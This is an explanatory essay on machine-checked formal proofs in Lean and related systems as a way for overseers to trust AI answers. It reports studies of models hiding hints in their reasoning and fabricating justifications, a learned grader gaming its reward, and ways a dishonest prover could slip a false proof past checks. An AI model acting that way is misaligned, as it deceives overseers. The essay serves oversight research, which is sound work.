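# Machine-checked formal proofs as the strongest form of answers certified by their steps

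## What it means for an answer to follow from its steps

A machine-checked formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that holds both a statement and the argument for it. The most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users are mostly mathematicians with long arguments to check and engineers who want to know that their software does what it should. AI systems now write formal proofs too, and the program checks them the same way it checks proofs written by people.

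That last property matters because anyone who uses an AI system must decide whether to rely on its answers, often without being able to check them unaided. The overseer is the person or institution making that decision. The answer may be a proof too long to read, or a claim about a program with a million lines. Mathematicians had a similar problem long before AI. The Simons Foundation's June 2026 article *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field. Nobody can personally verify every result they build on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust. They have less basis for trusting an AI system's answer, since its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

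### Judging the answer or judging the steps

An overseer can judge only the final result, which is called outcome-based supervision, or each step on the way to it, which is called process-based supervision. Both terms come from work on training language models, where the judgement serves as feedback, but the distinction applies just as well when someone only wants to know whether an answer is good.

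*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model's answer, 12, is right, but its working includes the claim that there are two days in a day, an error that anyone checking only the final number would miss.

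They used two error rates to count such cases. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. One of their models, trained only on whether its final answers were right, had a final-answer error of 23.5%, and another, trained to imitate solutions that people had written, had 22.3%. Their trace errors differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%. The human raters disagreed enough to make the trace error figures noisy, but the direction is what one would expect, because rewarding only the final answer does little to correct wrong steps.

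A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried process-based supervision on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems, then trained a second model on the labels to score new solutions. The highest-scoring of many candidate solutions had the right final answer on 78.2% of the test problems. A scoring model trained only on final answers did worse, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew.

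These are old models, and newer ones solve such problems easily. The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning has closed more slowly. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with competition experience graded solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final answers. Of 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 80.1% right, but the graders found sound reasoning in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers, none by a valid argument. In some of the flawed solutions, the models had found a pattern in a few examples and guessed that it held in general.

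For many purposes a lucky guess is fine. Uesato and colleagues suggest that outcome-based feedback suits cases where a reliable and complete test of the result exists. If the overseer can run such a test, the steps hardly matter. They matter when no such test exists. A proof of a theorem, for example, has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the overseer can only judge its steps.

Someone or something then has to judge the steps. Human labels are expensive, and people can't provide them for problems beyond human expertise, so the usual substitute is another language model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade written proofs and used its grades to train a proof-writing model, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate competition. Learned judges can therefore be very good, but they have the same weaknesses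 as other learned models. Shao and colleagues noticed that their judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low mark while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so they had to train another model to check the reported flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a learned judge only predicts whether a step is right, and a model in training can learn to exploit that prediction. An overseer who relies on such a judge therefore still has to trust a model.

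### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even if the overseer can read the steps and finds nothing wrong with them, they may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A language model's chain of thought is the working it writes out before or along with the answer. The computation happens in the network's internal activations, as Uesato and colleagues pointed out, and the text doesn't have to describe it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer.

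In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how often models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or fake metadata containing the answer. After confirming that a model had used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. The chains that left it out were, if anything, longer than the ones that mentioned it. In a second experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a case for the wrong option instead.

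The exact rates are uncertain. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint and found that they acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same transcripts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Anthropic concedes that its quiz questions were easy enough that the models did not really need to write anything down.

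Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activations while the model was still writing. On questions that mostly call for recall, the classifiers could identify the answer almost from the start, although the written reasoning continued for some time. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the activations and in the text at much closer to the same time, especially in DeepSeek-R1. So a chain of thought sometimes records the reasoning that produced the answer, but is sometimes written after the model has already reached it, and it is hard to tell which from the text alone.

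### Computing the answer from the steps

One way to avoid this problem is to stop the model from giving the answer itself. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a short program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. For example, if the question is how many cars are in a parking lot when 3 are there and 2 more arrive, the model writes a few lines of Python that set one quantity to 3, another to 2 and the total to their sum. The interpreter runs them and returns 5. The interpreter's output is used as the answer, so the stated steps are the ones that produced it. *Logic-LM* (2023) applied the same idea to logic puzzles, with a logic solver in place of the interpreter.

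The guarantee applies only after the program has been written. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that how the model gets from the question to the program remains opaque. The program can also faithfully record a mistake. Another of their examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplies densities for pears and water, and the solver compares them. If the figure for pears is wrong, the solver can't detect the error. In one case the system correctly answered that Karachi was among Alexander the Great's conquests, using a step that placed Afghanistan and India inside Pakistan.

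Newer models introduce another weakness, because they write a long chain of thought before the program and can solve the problem there, then build the program around the result. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts at scheduling, planning and logic problems and found the model doing at least some of the solver's work in 85% of the chains of thought. Usually the program still computed the answer afresh, so this work was wasted. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took some or all of the answer from the chain of thought, and 47 of those only printed it. When the answer in the chain was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while about a third of those that did their own search reached the right answer. When the copied answer is right, testing outputs alone does not reveal the copying.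 For these puzzles, hiding the problem's values from the model until the program ran removed 97% of the behaviour without reducing accuracy.

### Formal proof

A formal proof deals with the copying problem more directly. Writing down the conclusion gains the author nothing, because the checker wants the steps.

It begins with a formal statement, the claim in the proof assistant's own language, where every symbol has a fixed definition. Here is how one might state in Lean that the prime numbers never run out:

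`theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

For every natural number n, there is a prime p at least as large as n. A program can't establish this by checking each case, because there are infinitely many, but a proof can cover them all. In the modern form of Euclid's argument, we multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and let p be the smallest prime factor of the result. If p were smaller than n, it would divide the product. It also divides the product plus 1, so it would have to divide 1, which no prime does.

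A person reads that in a few seconds and fills in the gaps without noticing them. The formal version has to spell them out, for instance that every number above 1 has a prime factor, or that a number that divides two others also divides their difference. A formal proof is a chain of such steps, each applying a fixed rule of logic to definitions, theorems already proved, or axioms, which are statements accepted without proof as starting points. The proof assistant's kernel, a small program, checks the finished chain and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

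Lean's users share a library, Mathlib, so they don't have to start from the axioms each time. It had reached two million lines of code by late October 2025, according to van Doorn's *2 million* (2025), and contains more than 220,000 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. A typical session, as Rothgang describes it in *Growing mathlib*, goes roughly like this: the user imports what the theorem needs from the library, writes the statement, writes the proof with some help from the software, and has Lean check it. Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and several other proof assistants work in broadly similar ways.

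The prover is whoever produces the proof, whether a person, an AI system or a mixture of the two. The overseer doesn't need to trust it. The proof also doesn't have to reflect how the model reasoned. A model could find a proof by trying ten thousand dead ends, or for reasons it never wrote down, and the theorem would still follow from the steps. This differs from reading a chain of thought, where faithfulness matters, though whether it makes kernel checking a form of process-based supervision is a subtler question. Mathematicians already take advantage of this. The Simons Foundation notes that they can use AI-generated lemmas, the smaller results that go into a larger proof, without worrying that the AI made something up.

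The guarantee is also narrow. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the same article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. The theorem is correct but of no interest to anybody. Lean does not check whether a statement was worth proving, or whether it is the statement the overseer had in mind.

Relying on AI systems on the basis of machine-checked proof raises two questions. The first is what the check assures, including what else must hold before the kernel's acceptance of a proof means that the claim is true, and how much, if anything, can be inferred about the model that wrote the proof. The second is where the method can be used. Young observes that designs like that of Lyu and colleagues do not extend to open-ended reasoning, where nobody can translate the question into symbols. Formal proof needs such a translation too, and most of what people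 ask AI systems is not stated mathematically.

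## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean checks a proof much as ordinary programming languages check a program for simple mistakes. Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers, dates and text, and a type checker rejects a program that tries to take the square root of text. Lean's language also has types for mathematical statements. A proof is a piece of data whose type is the statement it proves, and the kernel is a type checker that checks whether the proof has that type.

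### Statements as types

The notation `a : T` means that `a` has type `T`, so `5 : ℕ` means that 5 is a natural number. When `p` is a statement, or proposition, `h : p` means that `h` is a proof of `p`. A proposition is a type, and proving it means constructing a member of that type, which is impossible for a false proposition because it has no members.

Most proofs are functions. A function of type `A → B` takes anything of type A and returns something of type B. If A and B are propositions, the function turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it is a proof that A implies B. "For all" statements work the same way, except that the type of the output can depend on the input. A proof of the earlier theorem about primes is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that some prime is at least as large as n.

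People write proofs in shorthand, but the kernel checks a proof term, the fully explicit version in a small core language. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes this language with six kinds of expression and about a dozen rules for working out their types, leaving aside the machinery for defining new types. Three of the rules do most of the work in a simple proof:

- Application: if f has type `∀ x : A, B` and a has type `A`, then `f a` has type `B` with a in place of x.
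- Abstraction: if e has type `B` on the assumption that x has type `A`, then the function `fun x : A => e` has type `∀ x : A, B`. When B doesn't mention x, this is just `A → B`.
- Conversion: if e has type `A`, and A and B come out the same when the kernel computes them, then e also has type `B`. A proof of 4 = 4 is therefore also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

### A worked example

Here is a complete Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

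`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part in round brackets introduces p and q as arbitrary propositions. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The symbol ∧ means "and". A proof of `p ∧ q` is a pair consisting of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. Writing `.1` or `.2` after a pair gives its first or second member, and the angle brackets build a new pair.

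So the proof is a function that takes a pair h and returns the same two members in the opposite order. Each part has a type:

| Part | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | `p ∧ q` | It is the function's input |
| `h.2` | `q` | It is the second member of a proof of `p ∧ q` |
| `h.1` | `p` | It is the first member of the same proof |
| `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | `q ∧ p` | It pairs a proof of q with a proof of p |
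| `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` | It takes `p ∧ q` and returns `q ∧ p` |

The type in the last row is the statement of the theorem, so the proof passes.

If the prover forgets to swap the two parts and writes `fun h => ⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the proof fails. The theorem's conclusion is `q ∧ p`, so the pair must start with a proof of q, but `h.1` has type p. The kernel compares p with q, and they don't match because they are different variables and neither can be reduced further. The same function would prove `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`, which is true but isn't the theorem. A human reader might accept the proof because "p and q" and "q and p" obviously mean the same thing, but that is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

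The term above is still shorthand. A part of Lean outside the kernel, the elaborator, expands it to this:

`fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) => @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)`

The @ signs mean that every input is written out. `And.intro` builds the pair from four inputs: two propositions, then a proof of each. Once the first two inputs are q and p, the application rule requires the third to have type q, and `And.right p q h` does. Normally, the elaborator would report the unswapped version as an error before it reached the kernel. The kernel would reject it anyway, and an overseer can rely on the kernel's rejection because it doesn't depend on how anyone produced the term.

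### Tactics and AI models

People almost never write the terms of long proofs by hand. They use tactics, programs that each build a piece of the term. For the theorem above one could write `by intro h; exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, where `intro h` sets up the function and `exact` supplies its body, or call a tactic that searches for a proof unaided. Some tactics are large programs that try thousands of possibilities. *Trust*, a guide by ammkrn, the developer of an independent Lean checker, explains that even complicated tactics don't have to be trusted, because each must produce a term that the kernel can check. If a bug makes a tactic produce a bad term, the kernel rejects it.

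An AI model can also write the tactics or the proof term itself. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes using AI provers to prove properties of code from the Linux operating system. The company has Lean's kernel check every proof and does not trust anything the AI has written.

This arrangement works only if the kernel alone can declare a proof finished. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching system, mentions a sister project that accepted its tactic engine's result without checking it and so reported a proof that didn't exist. In Peano Lab, the program that manages the session keeps its own copy of the original statement, and the checker compares the finished term with that copy.

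### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

A proof term is a complete object, so the prover can save it and give it to someone else. This makes it a certificate, an object delivered with an answer that lets others check the answer without trusting its producer. A proof assistant meets the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The logician Henk Barendregt coined the name in 1997, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, in a passage that pqnelson quotes. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, the main attraction is that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that program and the logic.

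Many people have written proof checkers for Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, lists more than 30, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. It runs them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, along with some corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. Lean's official kernel judges all 247 correctly. Running several checkers on one proof helps because a false proof can pass them all only where their flaws overlap, which ammkrn compares to circles in a Venn diagram. A disagreement between two checkers also exposes what Lean (2026) calls "bugs that neither would catch alone".

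An older way to protect a proof assistant from errors in its own tactics produces no certificate. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner's system, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs and kept running out of memory on a laboratory computer that could address little more than a megabyte. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner chose to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. M. J. C. Gordon, in a history that Paulson quotes, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the beginning of a proof to make room for the end.

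The programming language in such a system prevents tactics from creating theorems without proof. Theorems have their own protected type. Other code can store them and pass them around, but it can get a new one only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which carries out one rule of logic. In our example, one function would take the theorem "p and q" and return "q", another would return "p", and a third would join them into "q and p". No function would turn a proof of p into a proof of q. Isabelle, which Paulson created, and the HOL systems still use this LCF design.

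Both designs let people write untrusted tactics on top of a small trusted core, and either core can contain mistakes. The difference matters when the prover and the overseer are different parties. An LCF-style system guarantees a theorem only inside the running program, so an overseer has to rerun the prover's script and trust that system's kernel. With a proof term, the overseer can use any checker. Isabelle can also record proof terms for separate checking, which narrows the gap, but Lean produces them from the start.

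Neither kind of core checks the script of tactics that a person would read. Paulson thinks scripts should still be readable, because many mathematicians want assurance that doesn't depend on a computer, and because someone who follows the argument may notice a wrong definition.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Someone looking for a proof must choose what to do at each step. For `swap` there are few choices. For a serious theorem, they include which of Mathlib's theorems to apply, what to apply them to, and which intermediate claims to invent, and most don't lead to a proof. The proof term records only the choices that worked. The checker goes through the term part by part, works out each part's type from the types of its smaller parts, and checks that the types match where they are required to.

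This also explains why provers get big while checkers can stay small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* points out that, by results of Gödel and Turing, no prover of limited size can be general enough, but developers can always add features until it proves the theorems they care about. This produces large, ugly software that is hard to trust. A checker can stay small because it doesn't have to become more sophisticated to check proofs of harder theorems.

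Peano Lab's checker, which handles basic arithmetic, is 234 lines of Python. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for programs that come with a proof that they are safe to run. The system's trusted code is under 2,700 lines, including the logic and the definition of "safe". Nanoda, a checker for the whole of Lean that ammkrn wrote in Rust, has roughly 5,000 lines, depending on what one counts. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports a little over 1,000 lines in the core file of what appears to be the same program, and over 5,000 with the modules it imports. One person can read that much code in a few days. Lean's official kernel has extra features for speed, such as built-in arithmetic on very large numbers. Carneiro reports that additions of this kind have introduced soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof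 of something false.

Short code can still be subtle. Peano Lab gives an example from substitution, which a checker performs constantly. If we carelessly replace x with a variable named y in the formula "for every y, x = y", we get "for every y, y = y". This turns a claim that one particular thing equals everything, which is false of numbers, into one that is trivially true. Lean's kernel avoids name clashes by referring to a variable by its distance from where it is introduced, another of de Bruijn's ideas, but the code then has to adjust these distances correctly each time it moves an expression.

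Checking also takes some time, because the conversion rule can require a long computation to confirm that two types are the same, even when the proof is short. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. Both times are very short compared with the years that many people spent writing the library.

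In theory the problem is worse, because no program can always decide whether a term has a given type. Carneiro's 2019 thesis on Lean's logic, whose abstract appears in Broekhoff (2025), *Don't trust, verify*, proves this. Lean therefore uses a stricter test than the logic requires. The test can accept that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to establish that A equals C. It may therefore reject a correct proof, which the author must then rewrite with an extra step. This is the safer kind of error for an overseer, since the test lets in no bad proofs.

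### Axioms, unfinished proofs and native evaluation

The kernel checks that a proof follows from its starting points, or axioms, and the prover can add new ones. Lean accepts any well-formed proposition as an axiom. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual declares `False` as an axiom named `false_is_true` and uses it to prove the theorem `two_eq_five`, which states that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts both, because 2 = 5 follows from a contradiction. Lean tracks axioms so that users can detect such additions. The command `#print axioms two_eq_five` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, including `false_is_true`.

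In ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three names:

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b`. If two propositions imply each other, they are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`. Mathematicians often make new objects by lumping old ones together, as a clock face lumps together 3 and 15. This axiom makes things equal in the new type if the relation r held between them in the old one.
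- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α`. Given only that a type has a member, this supplies one, with no indication of which.

Together they imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Most mathematicians use this law without thinking about it. The theorem `swap` needs none of them.

An unfinished proof also shows up as an axiom. People building a long proof write `sorry` for the parts they haven't done yet, and Lean fills each gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a member of any type and so can prove anything. The editor warns about a `sorry` in a theorem's own proof, but Lean's reference manual explains that the blue double tick marking a proved theorem still appears when the theorem relies on another whose proof is incomplete. An overseer who looks only at the tick could therefore accept an incomplete proof, but printing the theorem's axioms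 reveals `sorryAx`.

Native evaluation is a more respectable shortcut. Some proofs require a lot of calculation, such as checking a huge number of cases, and the kernel calculates slowly. A tactic such as `decide +native` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and asserts the result as an axiom. This can save a lot of time, but it adds to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be a real one. It adds the compiler and every piece of fast code that a library substitutes for a slower definition. If one of those substitutes gives a different result from the definition it replaces, someone can use the mismatch to prove a falsehood.

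Until early 2026, one general axiom about trusting the compiler covered all such calculations. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each calculation would get its own axiom, which asserts only that calculation's result and links to the tactic that introduced it. The change arrived in Lean 4.29. One of the affected tactics, `bv_decide`, sends certain problems to an outside solver. Kim Morrison pointed out in the discussion that the solver returns a certificate, so nobody has to trust the solver itself. Users still have to trust the code in `bv_decide` that checks the certificate, because that code runs outside the kernel.

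### Whether the logic is consistent

Even with only the standard axioms, Lean's rules could conceivably allow a proof of a contradiction, and then no proof in Mathlib would be evidence that its theorem is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. At best, we can show that Lean is consistent if some better understood theory is.

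Carneiro's 2019 thesis did this for set theory. It starts from ZFC, the axioms that most mathematicians regard as the foundation of their subject, and adds the assumption that, for every whole number n, there are n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. The thesis proves that if this extended set theory is consistent, so is Lean. Carneiro calls the extra assumption relatively weak compared with others of its kind. A weaker one would not be enough, because one can construct models of ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals inside Lean.

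The proof translates Lean's types into sets and its terms into members of those sets. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. Carneiro then shows that whenever Lean's rules give a term a type, the term's translation belongs to that type's set. A proof of `False` would therefore have to translate to a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The proof needs large cardinals because Lean has an infinite series of universes, which are types whose members are types, and each universe needs a set large enough to contain everything Lean can build inside it. Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes.

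The thesis describes the logic of Lean 3. Carneiro acknowledges that two of Lean 4's additions affect the theory enough that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly, though work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. It would be surprising if these additions introduced a contradiction, but the published argument does not rule one out.

An overseer also needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", because by the incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute that axiom. But the axiom is false. Bresolin and Mamino use this example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* to explain why they wanted a stronger result than Carneiro's. In 2026 they proved one for second-order arithmetic, the language of statements about natural numbers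 and sets of natural numbers. A sentence in that language is provable in Lean's logic if and only if it is provable in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. They describe the extra assumption as infinitely many such cardinals, but the proof needs the weaker version in Carneiro's thesis, which assumes, for each n, that there are n of them.

Bresolin and Mamino give the example of the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If someone proved it in Lean, a proof in this version of set theory would also exist, so a mathematician who accepts that theory would have to accept the conjecture. Second-order arithmetic covers a lot of mathematics, including much of what people prove about real numbers, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. Bresolin and Mamino use the same description of Lean's logic as the 2019 thesis, so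 the question about Lean 4's additions applies to their result too.

### From acceptance to truth

All this makes it possible to spell out what has to hold before an overseer can go from "the kernel accepted this" to "the claim is true". There are five premises:

1. The checker checked the right file, meaning a proof of the theorem that the overseer asked for. Tactics can run any code while Lean builds a file, so a submission might slip a theorem past the kernel or change the notation to make an easier theorem look like the one requested.
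2. The checker is correct, as is the hardware it runs on. A soundness bug could let it accept a proof of something false, as one in Lean's kernel did in July 2026, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes.
3. The logic and the axioms are sound, so that what follows from them is true. The proof might depend on an extra axiom that is false, as `two_eq_five` does.
4. The statement is as intended. There may be a specification gap, a difference between what the formal statement says and what its reader takes it to say.
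5. For claims about the world, the assumptions are true of the world. A proof that a bridge will carry a certain load is no help if the builders used weaker steel than the proof assumes.

If a correct checker accepted the right file, the formal statement follows from the axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. If the logic and axioms are sound, the formal statement is true. If it also means what the overseer thinks it means, the claim the overseer had in mind is also true. In pure mathematics, this completes the argument. For a claim about a bridge, the proof shows only that the bridge will hold if the steel is as strong as assumed, so somebody still has to test the steel.

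None of the five premises is about the prover's honesty, competence, or reasons, so the proof of `swap` is equally good whether it came from a careful student, a program that generates terms at random, or a model trying to mislead its user.

The prover's honesty does affect how hard the overseer has to work to establish the premises, because a dishonest prover will look for a premise to break, while an honest one might break one by accident. Lean's manual recommends different checks for the two cases and treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed like malicious ones. For these it recommends comparator, Lean's tool for untrusted proofs. The overseer writes a file containing the statement, with a `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the prover's file in a sandbox, to isolate its code from the rest of the machine, and exports the proof term. It then confirms that the statement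 and every definition it depends on match the overseer's version, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every kernel it runs accepts the proof. In its strictest mode, comparator runs several independently written kernels.

Comparator covers most of the first premise and some of the second and third. The manual lists the remaining assumptions: the logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the overseer has written the right statement. An overseer can investigate each of these without knowing anything about the prover.

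## How formal proofs differ from other checkable answers

An overseer can check some answers other than formal proofs without trusting the prover. Some of these take only a short calculation to check, so a proof assistant adds little. The alternatives differ in whether anyone checks every step, whether a gap can go unnoticed, who or what judges the answer, and which kinds of claim they can certify.

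### Witnesses

The easiest claims to check are those a single example can settle. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, one can undo the map in a small region around that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

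In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives it in full. The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can confirm this on paper. For instance, putting the second point into the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Finding the map was much harder. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

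An object like this map is a witness, meaning that it settles a claim by having properties anyone can check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map in Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day. An overseer who can multiply polynomials has little need for these formal proofs, because they can check the map directly.

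But a witness can usually show only that something exists or that a general claim is false, so witnesses can settle only a small share of mathematical questions. When Tao wrote, the conjecture was still open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, no example will prove it.

### Programs that justify their output

In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues propose that programs should routinely supply witnesses. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w. A separate checker accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is the right output for x.

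One of their examples amounts to seating guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a seating plan. If it answers no, it returns a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The user has to understand why such a ring rules out a plan, but not how the program found the ring or why one always exists when there is no plan.

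A test suite gives weaker assurance. It runs a program on inputs with known correct outputs and doesn't examine the steps, so a bug can survive in any case that nobody tried. With a certifying program, a checker tests the output of every run. This doesn't show that the program is correct in general, but the checker will reject any wrong output.

Each problem needs its own kind of witness. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and they describe devising a suitable witness as an art form. They also prove that one can make any deterministic program certifying in a weaker sense, where the witness shows that either the output is right or the input was invalid, but not which. This method, their most general, requires a proof in some formal system that the program is correct.

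Proof-carrying code uses one from the start. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to be able to run code from strangers. A digital signature would show only who had written the code, and even trusted people make mistakes. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described the procedure in more detail:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do, such as which parts of memory it may read.
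2. The sender writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof.
3. The recipient's computer works out, from the code it received, a formula that guarantees the code is safe if the formula is true. It then checks that the proof proves this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Tampering with the code or the proof nearly always makes the check fail. If the check still passes, the altered code is safe too. The recipient has to trust the checking software and the policy, but not the sender.

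The policy also limits what the proof can show. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof establishes that the function reads only permitted memory and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum, so a function that always returned 0 would also pass.

### Steps judged by readers

A model that grades a chain of thought examines every step, whatever the claim is about. But its grading is learned, so it can accept a step that doesn't follow.

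The writer of a prose proof leaves out steps on purpose and expects a trained reader, such as a referee, to supply them. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that when an argument is spread over hundreds of papers, only a few experts in the world may be able to do this. Sometimes nobody can check the whole proof. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) describe the refereeing of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a great deal of computation, and after three years the referees reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales started a project to check it with proof assistants instead.

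Referees can judge a proof's writing and citations, which Lean's kernel does not check. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought thirty reviewers together for two days in October to grade prose solutions to ten problems. The best system got nine right, but the reviewers found much of the writing poor and some of the citations inadequate.

| Answer | Is every step checked? | Can a gap be left? | Who or what judges? | What can it certify? |
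|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing test suite | No, only outputs | Yes, in any untested case | A program that compares outputs | Behaviour on the chosen inputs |
| Simple witness | Yes, the check is the whole argument | No, if the calculation is complete | Anyone who can do the calculation | That something exists, or that a general claim is false |
| Certifying algorithm | No, only the output and its witness | Not for that output | A small checker | One output at a time, where someone has devised a witness |
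| Proof-carrying code | Yes | No | A small checker | That code obeys a published policy |
| Graded chain of thought | Yes, but fallibly | Yes | Another model | Any claim in words |
| Refereed prose proof | No, readers fill in the rest | Yes | Experts | Any mathematical claim |
| Formal proof | Yes | No | The kernel | Any claim that someone can state formally and prove from the axioms |

A formal proof is the limiting case of a refereed argument. Breaking an argument into smaller steps reduces the skill needed to judge each one. When every step applies a single fixed rule, judging takes no skill, so a small program can check the argument and reject it if a step is missing.

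Formal proofs can also contain witnesses. In Lean, you can prove that something exists by supplying the object and a proof that it has the required property. The Jacobian counterexample becomes a formal proof once someone adds the calculation that verifies it. But Lean's kernel can also check proofs of statements about infinitely many cases, for which there is no object to supply.

Formal proof lets a machine check every step of arguments for a very wide range of claims, but it isn't always the best choice. Checking the Jacobian map by hand requires trusting less software than checking it in Lean, and a referee can assess an argument that nobody has managed to formalise.

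### Open problems as a test of AI systems

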